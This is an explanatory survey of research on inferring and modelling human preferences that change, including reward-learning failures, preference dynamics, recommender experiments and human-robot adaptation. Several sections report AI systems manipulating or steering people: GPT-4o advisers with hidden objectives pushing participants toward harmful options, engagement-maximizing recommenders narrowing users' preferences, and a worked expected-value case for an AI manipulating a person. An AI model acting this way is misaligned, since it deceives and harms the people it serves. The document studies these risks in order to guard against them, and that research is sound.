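Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to say a person's reward function has changed when only their beliefs about the world have changed. They cite work by Lang and colleagues on belief change and on the risk that an AI will deceive its user.

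### When means look like ends

Carroll and colleagues relate the question to Dietrich and List's 2013 distinction between fundamental and derived preferences. If the person switched to B because of the reviews, their preference for B derives from a lasting preference for good food and a new belief about where to find it. A designer could count only changes in fundamental preferences as changes in reward.

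*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains that standard reward learning makes it hard to tell a change in values from a change in beliefs or self-knowledge. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for health. An assistant should cook more vegetables for someone who enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream for someone who eats vegetables only for health.

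Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method for learning a person's reward function can get it completely wrong, even with unlimited data. They assume that people compare pairs of short steps that start from the same situation, and that people judge each step by its immediate reward plus the future reward they expect. The learner, however, assumes that people judge by immediate reward alone. The reward at the shared starting point cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the future that each step leads to. The learner therefore recovers the person's value function, which measures expected future reward, and mistakes it for the reward function.

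Their example has three states, which can be pictured as ordinary days, packing and a holiday. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing −1 and a holiday a large amount, say 100. On an ordinary day the person has a 1% chance of getting leave, which lets them start packing. They can then go on holiday the next day or keep packing, and after the holiday they return to ordinary days. The best policy is to pack for one day and then go on holiday, which gives an average reward of about 0.97 per day.

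Packing leads to a holiday, so its expected future reward is high, and the method learns a reward of about 97 for packing and 99 for the holiday, relative to 0 for an ordinary day. An AI that maximizes this learned reward packs forever. The learned reward is then about 97 per day, but the person gets −1 per day, the worst average any policy can produce.

With longer comparisons, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture leads to the same disaster in their example if the holiday is valuable enough and leave is rare enough. The theorem covers only this example, and they say their exact definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real cases. They expect similar failures wherever the best outcomes are hard to repeat but the steps towards them are easy to repeat.

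The result also explains how a change in beliefs can look like a change in preferences. Suppose the person learns that the hotel provides everything they need. Packing no longer gives them any options they wouldn't have without it, so they stop packing, and the learned reward for packing falls sharply. They never liked packing, but a designer who ran the method before and after would conclude that their preferences had changed.

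### Why more data is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions no method can work out people's values, beliefs and mistakes all at once, however many observations it has. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including their biases.

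They let the AI know the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. For the lunches, this includes what the person would choose after reading the reviews and after a free meal. Even so, every reward function is compatible with the policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Three extreme explanations fit the lunches perfectly:

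- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, which is to eat A before the reviews and B after them.
- The person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't identify what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any correct pair must contain enough information to produce the policy, and the extreme pairs contain little else, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

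Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that sensible explanations are longer. An accurate account of human bias would have to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture because nobody has a precise definition of a sensible explanation.

One of their examples combines a difference in beliefs with a difference in values. A poker player has a very strong hand, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat, but her opponent is playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, because he seems confident, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each explains the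 call when paired with the matching belief.

Watching her play when she knows his cards would help only if the observer already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest also looking at how she reaches the decision. If she follows a procedure that calculates odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, that is evidence that she wants money. But someone would first have to establish what each part of the procedure means, which is difficult when the procedure is in a human brain.

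The same ambiguity affects manipulation. Suppose an AI uses propaganda or drugs to make someone pursue a new goal. The AI may have changed what the person wants, or it may have forced them to act against what they still want. Both explanations predict the same behaviour.

An AI may decide to manipulate a person even if it is unsure whether this would change the person's values. Suppose the person can get 5 by their original reward function if left alone. The AI can instead give them a goal that is easy to satisfy, so that the outcome scores 10 by the new reward function and 4.8 by the original. If the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the new goal would truly be the person's own, manipulating them has an expected score of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4.8 = 5.06, which is higher than the 5 from leaving them alone.

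Inferring what people want is still possible despite these results. People do it all the time, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what sensible behaviour looks like and which goals are likely, which nobody could learn from observation alone. The lunch tests also rely on such assumptions, namely that people tend to pick what they expect to enjoy and that they believe credible reviews.

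### Models of people who are mistaken or still learning

A designer can make the assumptions explicit by listing the kinds of mistakes people may make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, which is time-inconsistent. This method gives more weight to combinations of preferences and biases that make the person's choices more likely.

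Suppose Alice plans to skip fast food but then orders it. A learner that allows only for random errors becomes surer with each order that she likes fast food more than health. A learner that also allows for present bias can explain both the plan and the order with fixed values of 10 for fast food and 15 for health, and a present-bias factor of 0.5 that halves delayed rewards. But it may still mistake biases missing from its model for preferences.

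*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* deals with people who don't yet know their own tastes. A multi-armed bandit is the problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round of the assistive version, the person suggests an option, the robot accepts it or picks another, and the person experiences the result. The robot observes the person's suggestions but not how much they enjoy the results.

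If the robot assumes that people already know what they like, both can settle permanently on the worse option. Suppose lunch A averages 5, while lunch B is worth 10 on four days out of five and 0 on the fifth, for an average of 8. Someone who always picks whatever has gone best so far tries B on a bad day and returns to A for good. The robot takes their most frequent choice as their preference and serves A too, so the person gets an average of 3 less a day than B would give them. The paper proves that this kind of failure can have positive probability and last forever.

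Its experiments used simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. For some kinds of learner, a model that treated them as already knowing their tastes estimated the rewards less accurately after five choices than before any had been observed. Among people who usually picked the option with the best record, a robot with the correct model of their learning raised the total reward by about 2.1, while a robot that treated them as already knowing their tastes lowered it by about 4.

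A choice can also be informative without expressing a preference. Some of the simulated people repeated an option after a good result and switched at random after a bad one. This strategy does badly without help because it abandons good options after any unlucky result. But a robot can infer from each choice whether the last result was good. With a robot that used this information, these people fell only 3.5 points short of always having the best option. The best strategy that anyone used without help fell 3.2 points short.

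In a variant where the robot must either act or let the person choose, the trained robot first tried the options so that the person could learn what they liked, then watched what the person chose, and then picked the apparent favourite itself. This resembles the free-lunch test and has the same weakness. The model assumes that the average rewards are fixed and only need to be discovered. If the person instead acquires a taste for whatever they eat, the robot's trials may create the preference it later observes.

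*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* removes the robot's influence and studies an observer who only watches. One example is a film recommender whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The paper considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner's estimate of the rewards becomes accurate, but their choices stay partly random. The table shows whether an observer's average error can also be made to shrink towards zero, for three measures of error:

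| Learner | Loss from acting on the predicted reward | Error in choice probabilities | Error in the reward numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Yes | No | No |
| Boltzmann | Conjectured | Conjectured | Yes |

For a no-regret learner in the simplest setting, the observer can predict that the learner's latest choice is the best one. The observer's total loss is at most the learner's total loss plus 1. But the observer can't learn how much worse the other options are, because someone who always chooses B over A behaves the same way whether A is slightly worse or terrible.

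An observer can infer the size of the reward difference from how often a Boltzmann learner chooses A. The observer finds the rewards that would produce the proportions seen so far, fixing their total in advance because choices reveal only differences. Suppose the lunch customer picks B 12% of the time for 20 days and 95% of the time after that. The true difference is 3 in favour of B. The estimate rises from about 1.3 after 100 days to about 2.8 after 2,000, because the early choices become a smaller share of the total.

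Discounting the early choices is appropriate if the person was discovering a taste. If their values changed instead, the early choices accurately reflected what they wanted at the time, and this method gradually discards that information. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the later self knows the person's preferences better than the earlier self did.

### Where to draw the line

Kanwal and Tran build the separation into the model itself. They track the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and the person's beliefs b separately, and all three can change at each step:

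P(x′, θ′, b′ | x, θ, b, a, m).

Here a is the AI's action and m is the design of the interaction, such as how the system frames its options. Having separate terms lets a designer distinguish changes caused by what the AI has learned to do from changes caused by the interface.

When a model represents beliefs as a separate variable, a designer can place limits on them directly. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system may not increase the expected error in any factual belief that shapes the person's preferences. Suppose the assistant raises the person's probability that the café is good from 0.3 to 0.8, and the designer measures error as the squared gap between that probability and the truth. If the café is bad, the error rises from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.8² = 0.64, so the rule forbids the lie. If the café is good, the same message reduces the error from 0.7² = 0.49 to 0.2² = 0.04, so the rule allows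 it.

The rule doesn't require the assistant to correct mistakes it didn't cause. An assistant that gains from a person's false belief can comply by saying nothing. The rule also doesn't prevent the assistant from changing someone's values while their beliefs stay the same, which is why Kanwal and Tran separately limit changes in preferences.

A model can give beliefs and preferences separate variables, but Kanwal and Tran say that the system must still infer both from behaviour, feedback and language, so it still faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. They also note that beliefs and preferences may affect each other. In their earlier research, students' educational preferences rested partly on inaccurate folk theories, and changed when the researchers corrected those theories.

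That finding supports the view that the distinction is workable. Medicine relies on a similar distinction. Kanwal and Tran point to accounts of informed consent that distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. Someone who rejects the distinction would also have trouble explaining why it is wrong for an assistant to lie about a café.

Carroll and colleagues think that modelling beliefs separately is important, but that doing so always involves value judgements. A designer who bases the objective on correct beliefs, for example, assumes that a misinformed self should not have the final say. Someone must also decide which facts a person needs and how vividly to present them. Suppose a meat eater sees photographs of a slaughterhouse and becomes a vegetarian. Two designers could agree on everything the person saw, said and did, yet one may say that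 the photographs supplied missing information and the other that they changed the person's values through disgust.

Kanwal and Tran accept that their own modelling choices involve such commitments. They restrict their rule to factual errors, exclude moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is limited. But a judgement can involve values without being arbitrary. For example, inspectors can check how well a café keeps its kitchen clean, and most customers would consider that relevant. The distinction between a change in values and a change in beliefs or self-knowledge is most secure in cases like this. It is least secure when a person may have either discovered a taste they already had or acquired a new one, since that person's behaviour may never show which happened.

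Bob's case could depend on this distinction. If influenced Bob wants conspiracy theories only because he thinks they are true, an objective that uses correct beliefs would favor natural Bob's preferences. It need not favor tired Diana's, since she may have the same beliefs about exercise on the couch as after a workout. But if Bob has come to enjoy the theories for their own sake, and would keep reading them after learning that they are false, natural Bob and influenced Bob would still have different preferences.

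## Can the way preferences change be learned from data?

In the examples so far, the designer knows how likely each preference change is. Alice switches between soup and pizza on 10% of days, and Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist whenever the system shows him the content. To build a real assistant, someone has to estimate the preference dynamics, P(θ′ | θ, s, a), which give the probability of each next preference state given the current one, the external state and the AI's action. The data are usually records of what a system did and what people then chose.

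### Counting changes

The task would be simple if designers could see preference states. They would collect every case in which a person in state θ experienced action a in situation s, and calculate how often the person was in θ′ at the next step. For example, if the assistant did nothing in 1,000 cases where someone was in the soup state, and the person was in the pizza state the next day in 100 of them, the estimated probability of that change would be 10%, give or take about one percentage point.

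This method needs three assumptions:

- **Everyone changes in the same way.** Suppose half of all users have a 2% chance of switching each day and the other half have an 18% chance. The pooled estimate of 10% is correct on average, but it implies that 35% of users will go ten days without switching. The true figure is 48%.
- **Preference states are observable.** In practice, designers see only choices, ratings and other behaviour.
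- **The data cover every combination of preference state, situation and action.** With 10 preference states, 20 situations and 5 actions there are 1,000 combinations, so 100 cases of each would require 100,000 observed steps. No record covers an action that no system has tried, and a more capable AI may discover new ways to influence people.

### When only choices are visible

Treating each choice as if it revealed the preference state greatly exaggerates how often people change. Alice follows her current preference 80% of the time. Even when she stays in the same state for two days, her choices differ 32% of the time by chance. Including the days when she does switch, they differ about 36% of the time. A designer who counted each difference as a change of preference would estimate her switching rate at about 36% instead of the actual 10%.

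A hidden Markov model avoids this mistake by separating the state, which changes from day to day, from the choice, which is a noisy sign of it. The standard way to fit one is the Baum-Welch algorithm:

1. Guess the switching probability and, if it is unknown, how often people in each state pick each option.
2. Use the guess to work out how likely Alice is to have been in each state on each day, and how likely she is to have switched each night. This step uses the whole record, so a pizza on Thursday makes it more likely that she had already switched by Wednesday.
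3. Add up the probabilities of a switch and divide by the number of nights. The result is the new guess. If the AI took different actions, do this separately for the nights that followed each action.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

Suppose Alice picks soup for three days and then pizza for three days. The designer knows that she follows her preference 80% of the time and considers both preferences equally likely on the first day. If the designer first guesses a 30% chance of switching each night, the expected number of switches over the five nights, given her six choices, is 1.32, so the next guess is 1.32/5, or 26%. The one after that is 25%, and the guesses settle at about 24%.

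The result can depend on the starting point. If the designer starts with a guess of 95%, the procedure ends at 100%, meaning Alice changes her preference every night. Under that estimate, her six choices are less than half as likely as under the 24% estimate, but no small adjustment improves it. Designers therefore run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result. Six days are also far too few for a reliable estimate.

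Longer records help separate noisy choices from changing preferences. Someone who always followed their current preference but switched preferences on 36% of days would change their order from one day to the next as often as Alice does. But that person's choices two days apart would differ 46% of the time, compared with 38% for Alice. This comparison works only if there are two states and the chance of switching stays the same, as the model assumes.

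### A learned model of recommender users

Two years before the DR-MDP paper, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning how users' preferences change from a recommender's past interactions with them. They decided against Baum-Welch because it requires the designer to know the hidden state's dimension and, as they describe it, assumes that the state changes linearly. They expected neither condition to hold for real users.

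In this model, a user's preferences at time t are a vector u_t, and each item is a vector x. The user's engagement with an item is the dot product u_t · x, which is larger when the item matches their preferences better. At each step, the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the user chooses one. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by exp(β × u_t · x), a version of the Boltzmann rule. The designer has to know this rule in advance, but doesn't have to know how preferences change.

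A neural network learns the rest:

1. It takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. The choice rule combines this distribution with the next slate to give a probability for each item.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the items users really chose get higher probabilities.

To predict the effects of a new recommender, the designer has it produce a slate, samples a choice from the model, adds both to the history and repeats. An earlier recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also describe how to estimate a user's initial preferences from later choices and simulate a different history from the beginning.

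They tested the method on simulated users because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. These users followed a model adapted from economics, in which people partly choose their own preferences. People move towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy, but they also care about engagement as judged by their current preferences. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and users started near 130°. Their choices were less random near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by steering them there. The data consisted of 10,000 ten-step histories, 7,500 of which were used for training.

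The network predicted users' next preferences almost as accurately as a calculation that used the true dynamics, even when the choice rule was somewhat wrong. A wrong choice rule made the network worse at predicting users' choices, and designers can check the accuracy of those predictions with real users.

Carroll and colleagues also needed a baseline for how preferences would change without a recommender. Ideally, it would show how people change when they can see all the content and choose freely. Since no such data exist, they used a recommender that picks slates at random. The network had no training data from this recommender, but its predictions for 1,000 users resembled what happened to 1,000 simulated users. However, random slates also influenced users in the simulation, shifting their preferences in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

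The researchers then compared a myopic recommender with one that maximized engagement over many steps, and trained a penalized version of each. They scored the items that users chose in three ways, which roughly correspond to real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. The penalized recommenders maximized all three scores with equal weight. With the true dynamics used for training and scoring, the results were:

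| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random slates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' preferences into one small region, where they chose items they would not have valued under their original preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but kept users much closer to both baselines.

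In practice, a designer would have to use the learned dynamics for both training and scoring. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalized long-horizon recommender still ranked above the ordinary one, but the learned model overestimated the ordinary one's scores. It estimated a sum of 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. Judged by the preferences users would have had under random slates, the estimate was 1.48 and the true score was −1.83. A designer choosing between the two recommenders would still have picked the better one, but a designer willing to deploy any recommender with a positive score on that last measure would have approved a harmful one. A likely reason for the error is that a recommender that steers users produces histories unlike those in the training data.

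The experiment shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. But Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward steering, and they expect real users' preferences to change in more complex ways, which may take much more data to learn. The choice rule may also fail in practice, for example if people click strategically to train their feeds.

### Following a reward as it changes

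Neuroscientists have a related problem, because animals can't say what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and it usually assumes that the function is fixed. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let it vary over time. They describe the reward for being in place s at time t as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps":

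r_t(s) = α₁,t × u₁(s) + α₂,t × u₂(s) + …

Each map u gives a fixed reward to every place, and each weight α changes slowly over time. This model has far fewer unknowns than one with a separate reward for each place and time. In one simulation with 25 places and 50 time steps, two maps and their weights need only 150 numbers instead of 1,250. The fitting procedure alternates between adjusting the maps with the weights held fixed and adjusting the weights with the maps held fixed.

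Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. For thirsty mice, it found one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded home. The water port was the most rewarding place for about the first six seconds of a trip, and then home became the most rewarding. For mice that weren't thirsty and had no water port, it found a home map and a map that favoured exploration. In both groups, the method predicted the paths left out of the fitting much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

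This is good evidence that changing rewards can explain real behaviour, but it doesn't provide the dynamics that a DR-MDP needs, because the weights depend only on time. If a mouse stops seeking water, the fitted model doesn't show whether drinking or the passage of time caused the change, so it can't predict what would happen if someone blocked the water port. A recommender designer would have the same problem working out whether recommendations or an election raised a user's interest in politics.

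The method also can't determine the overall level of reward at each time step. Under real-time reward, the best policy can depend on that level, as it did for the person with a low-scoring and a high-scoring self.

Later methods make different assumptions about how rewards change. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces smooth drift with switches between separate reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also lets an animal's decisions depend on its history, since mice are known to use past rewards and decisions when choosing. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) learns recurring patterns of behaviour, then subtracts the expected future reward to recover the immediate reward. This subtraction is practical only with discrete states,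 so the paper tests it in discrete environments.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why such assumptions are necessary. If the reward can change, the usual ambiguity about which reward function explains the behaviour can arise again at every step. The paper deals with this by preferring explanations in which the reward changes only a few times, or in which rewards are built from a small set of shared features.

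The choice of assumption can affect what a designer does. Suppose Alice picks soup 80% of the time in the first week, 50% in the second and 20% in the third. Her taste may have drifted gradually, or she may have switched once in the middle of the second week. With only 21 choices, a designer could barely tell the two apart. But a designer who assumes a single switch will look for something that happened in the second week, while one who assumes drift will look for a steady influence.

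Observing people in different circumstances can reduce the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, cites a proof that data from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that a learned reward works in new ones, even if the data don't fully determine the reward. The proof doesn't address whether an AI caused any preference changes in the data.

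### Why the data can suggest influence that isn't there

Recommenders choose what to show people partly based on what those people are like, so an item can appear to change preferences when it has no effect on them.

Suppose half of a platform's users are prone to change, with a 50% chance that their preferences change in a given month. The other half are stable, with a 5% chance. What users see has no effect on these chances. The recommender shows a certain video to 80% of the prone users and 20% of the stable ones, perhaps because prone users click on more new things.

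| | Prone users in the group | Share who change |
|---|---|---|
| Shown the video | 80% | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41% |
| Not shown it | 20% | 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% |

A designer who counts changes would conclude that the video raises the chance of a change by 27 percentage points. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the designer more confident in this wrong conclusion. The error is due to confounding, because being prone to change affects both what people see and whether they change.

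Confounding can also hide real influence. Suppose the video raises everyone's chance of changing by 20 points, but the recommender shows it to only 20% of prone users and to 80% of stable ones. Then 34% of those who see it change (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 25%), compared with 41% of those who don't, so the video appears to keep people's preferences stable.

A designer who knows which users are prone can compare viewers with non-viewers separately among prone users and among stable users. In the original example, prone users change 50% of the time and stable users 5% of the time, whether or not they see the video, so the video's apparent effect disappears. This amounts to including proneness in the preference state or the external state. But proneness is usually hidden, and a designer may not know that it matters.

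Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulation. Their recommenders choose slates using only past slates and choices, and the network receives the same history, so the slates users see carry no further information about who is prone to change. A real platform may also use a person's age, location or friends, and researchers who have only the click records can't account for those.

### What randomized experiments add

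A randomized experiment removes the correlation between what people are like and what they see. If a coin toss decides who sees the video, about half of each group will be prone, and about 27.5% of each group will change. With 1,000 users in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of about two points, so a false effect of 27 points would be extremely unlikely. This works even if the designer doesn't know that some users are more prone than others.

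Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran such an experiment on AI advice with 233 participants. *PNAS* published a version of the study in September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three advisers, all based on GPT-4o:

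- The neutral adviser had instructions to act for the user's benefit.
- The manipulative adviser had a hidden objective. It got 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and 0 for the best one.
- The strategy-enhanced adviser had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

Each participant considered three situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. In each one they rated four options from 1 to 10, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One option was designed to be the best for the situation. The others were harmful, such as a product that didn't exist or a coping strategy based on self-blame. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice and compared it before and after the conversation:

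| Adviser | Financial: harmful shift | Financial: shift to best | Emotional: harmful shift | Emotional: shift to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Strategy-enhanced | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

More than a quarter of financial decisions shifted towards harm even in the neutral group, so only the excess over that rate is evidence that the hidden objective had an effect. In the results section, the excess for the manipulative adviser is about 33 percentage points. The abstract gives different rates, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would make the excess about 27 points, but the effect is large either way. A "harmful shift" also includes moving from one harmful option to another, so not every shift made the participant's choice worse.

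Giving the adviser a list of manipulation tactics added little, which suggests that a hidden objective was enough to manipulate participants. Most participants called the manipulative advisers helpful, including 86.8% of those who got financial advice from the adviser without the list. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore have missed most of the problem.

The study is strong evidence that biased advice can change people's stated preferences within one conversation. It doesn't show how long the changes last, because participants gave their second ratings right after the conversation. Sabour and colleagues leave long-term effects to future work. A preference that reverts the next day and one that stays changed for a year would produce the same ratings in this experiment, even though modeling them would require very different dynamics.

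The study also does not show that anyone's values changed. Participants may simply have believed false claims, since the strategy-enhanced adviser sometimes invented information. Researchers could test this by correcting the false claims and asking for a third rating, although some people might keep their second rating just to be consistent.

The participants also judged hypothetical options for an imagined user whose needs the researchers had specified, so their own money and friendships were not at stake. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that people may have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study, and that other AI models may manipulate people more or less effectively than GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o.

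The experiment estimates the effect of each adviser's policy over ten or more turns, but specifying a DR-MDP requires the effect of a single message on someone in a particular preference state. Testing every possible sequence of messages is impractical, since even three kinds of message over ten turns give 59,049 sequences. Researchers could instead randomize the message at each turn and combine the results using a model like the hidden Markov model. That would require far fewer participants, but it would work only if the model's preference states captured everything about the earlier conversation that affected the next change.

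Collecting the data would also require someone to send the harmful messages. Sabour and colleagues protected their participants by using hypothetical decisions, excluding people who reported mental or physical illness, and explaining the best options afterwards. These precautions are reasonable, but they keep researchers from observing lasting harm to vulnerable people, the outcome a designer would most need the model to predict.

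## What happens when the person and the AI adapt to each other?

A record of how people's preferences changed describes their response to the systems they were using at the time. Someone who learns how a new system works may respond to it differently, even if it shows them the same things. A DR-MDP can't represent this because it models the person as part of the AI's environment. Alice's reaction can depend on what her assistant does now and, if the state records it, on what it did before, but not on what she expects it to do next.

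A real Alice could refuse a pizza she would enjoy so that the assistant stops offering it. She could ignore its praise of soup because she suspects it is steering her. If developers retrained the assistant, she could change her behaviour the same day. We need a model with a second decision-maker to represent someone who plans, teaches and resists in these ways.

### Adding a second player

The usual model is a stochastic game. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) defines the two-player version with the same parts as an MDP, except that each player has their own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on what both players do. Adding a preference state gives:

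- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a_H, a_R), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the AI's
- a reward function R_θ(s, a_H, a_R, s′) for the person in each preference state
- a reward function for the AI, which may be the same as the person's, as in an assistance game, or may be something else, such as clicks.

If the person picks a_H by a fixed rule, the AI is again the only decision-maker. Otherwise, the outcome depends on who commits to a plan first.

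Suppose a recommender can show either cooking videos or angry political clips. The user can watch everything, or check each video first and watch only the cooking. Checking costs the user 1 unit of effort. Each cell gives the user's score and then the recommender's:

| | Recommender shows clips | Recommender shows cooking |
|---|---|---|
| User watches everything | 2, 5 | 5, 3 |
| User checks first | −1, 0 | 4, 3 |

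If both choose at the same time, the user does better by watching everything, no matter what the recommender shows. The recommender therefore shows clips, and the user gets 2.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. If the user leads and commits to checking, the recommender does best by showing cooking videos, and the user gets 4. If the recommender leads, it commits to clips and the user gets 2 again.

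Many developers instead retrain their systems at intervals on recent behaviour. Suppose the recommender starts with clips, and in each later period shows whatever would have scored best given the user's behaviour in the previous period. Over three periods, a user who never checks gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while a user who checks twice and then stops gets −1 + 4 + 5 = 8. Over two periods, checking once gains nothing, because −1 + 5 equals 2 + 2. The user therefore has to plan over at least three periods to benefit from checking. A user who stops checking as soon as the cooking videos appear will get clips again after the next retraining.

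### Robots that plan for human adaptation

Much of the experimental work on mutual adaptation comes from robotics. In an early model from 2016, the person switches to the robot's way of doing a task with some probability, and otherwise keeps their own. A 2025 review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, lists the study behind this model as a table-carrying task with 69 participants. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues replaced the model in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) because people often respond to what a robot does without copying its whole plan.

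In their experiment, a person and a robot clear a table together in each of three rounds. The person puts cups in a bin, and the robot picks up bottles. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock the bin off the table when it reaches for the near bottle, or that it can't lift the far bottle until someone empties it. The score is the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round:

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
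|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot acts first in each round, and the person responds with whatever seems best to them. At the start, the person expects no trouble, so they only clear cups. After each round, they have a 90% chance of learning the true scores for the action the robot just took, but they learn nothing about its other actions.

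Under this model, the robot does best by trying for both bottles in every round. The first attempt will fail and score 0, but it shows the person what to do. The expected total is 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56. A robot that assumes people learn the whole table from any one action would instead start with the near bottle and then try for both. Its expected total would be 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56, but if people learn only about the action they saw, it actually gets 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

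With 60 participants, the robot that expected partial learning scored 42% more than the other when it had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them and told the robot. In one group that worked with the overconfident robot, six out of ten people didn't empty the bottle in the second round. This is good evidence that a robot should model what people learn from it, at least over a few rounds. In long simulations, the advantage shrank because people eventually learned everything.

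Nikolaidis and colleagues model a person whose strategy changes as their belief about the robot's abilities changes. They describe the person as maximizing a reward function that changes over time, but the true scores are fixed and the person wants a high score throughout. In the model, the person only reacts to each move and never acts to change what the robot will do later.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) studies partners who change their strategy between encounters. Its method compresses the last encounter into a few numbers that predict the partner's next strategy. The robot then looks for actions that will lead the partner to strategies the robot can handle well. The method was tested with two robot arms playing air hockey, where the attacker always aimed away from where the defender last blocked. The defender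 stopped 91% of the final 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard algorithm that didn't model the attacker. The defender also earned a bonus for blocks on the left, and it got the attacker to shoot left 41% of the time. The maximum possible was about half, because the attacker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

Xie and colleagues' robot played a human expert using a version of the method that predicts the opponent's strategy without trying to influence it. It blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the standard algorithm. They had planned to test the full method on people, but it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed too often when people shot imprecisely. The study therefore shows that a robot can anticipate one person's changes of strategy, but the evidence that it can influence them comes only from tests with other machines. The opponent's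 goal of scoring stays the same throughout.

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked and used only those recordings to train an AI that influenced its human partners. In one task, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The AI put a plate on the counter near its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this strategy, but some players had put plates down by mistake and others had picked up nearby plates, and the training method combined these two behaviors.

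In another task, soups made only from tomatoes earned double. The AI blocked its partner's way to the onions until it inferred that the partner was heading for the tomatoes, and then went back to its own work. In tests with ten people, the AI earned more than the methods it was compared with. With a scripted partner that always picked onions, all the methods did about equally well, so the gain probably came from people changing what they did.

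Again, the players' strategies changed. The model has a hidden variable for the partner's strategy but none for what the partner enjoys. Hong and colleagues warn that the same skill could do harm if the AI has the wrong objective, with recommender systems as the obvious example.

### When a new job becomes a new taste

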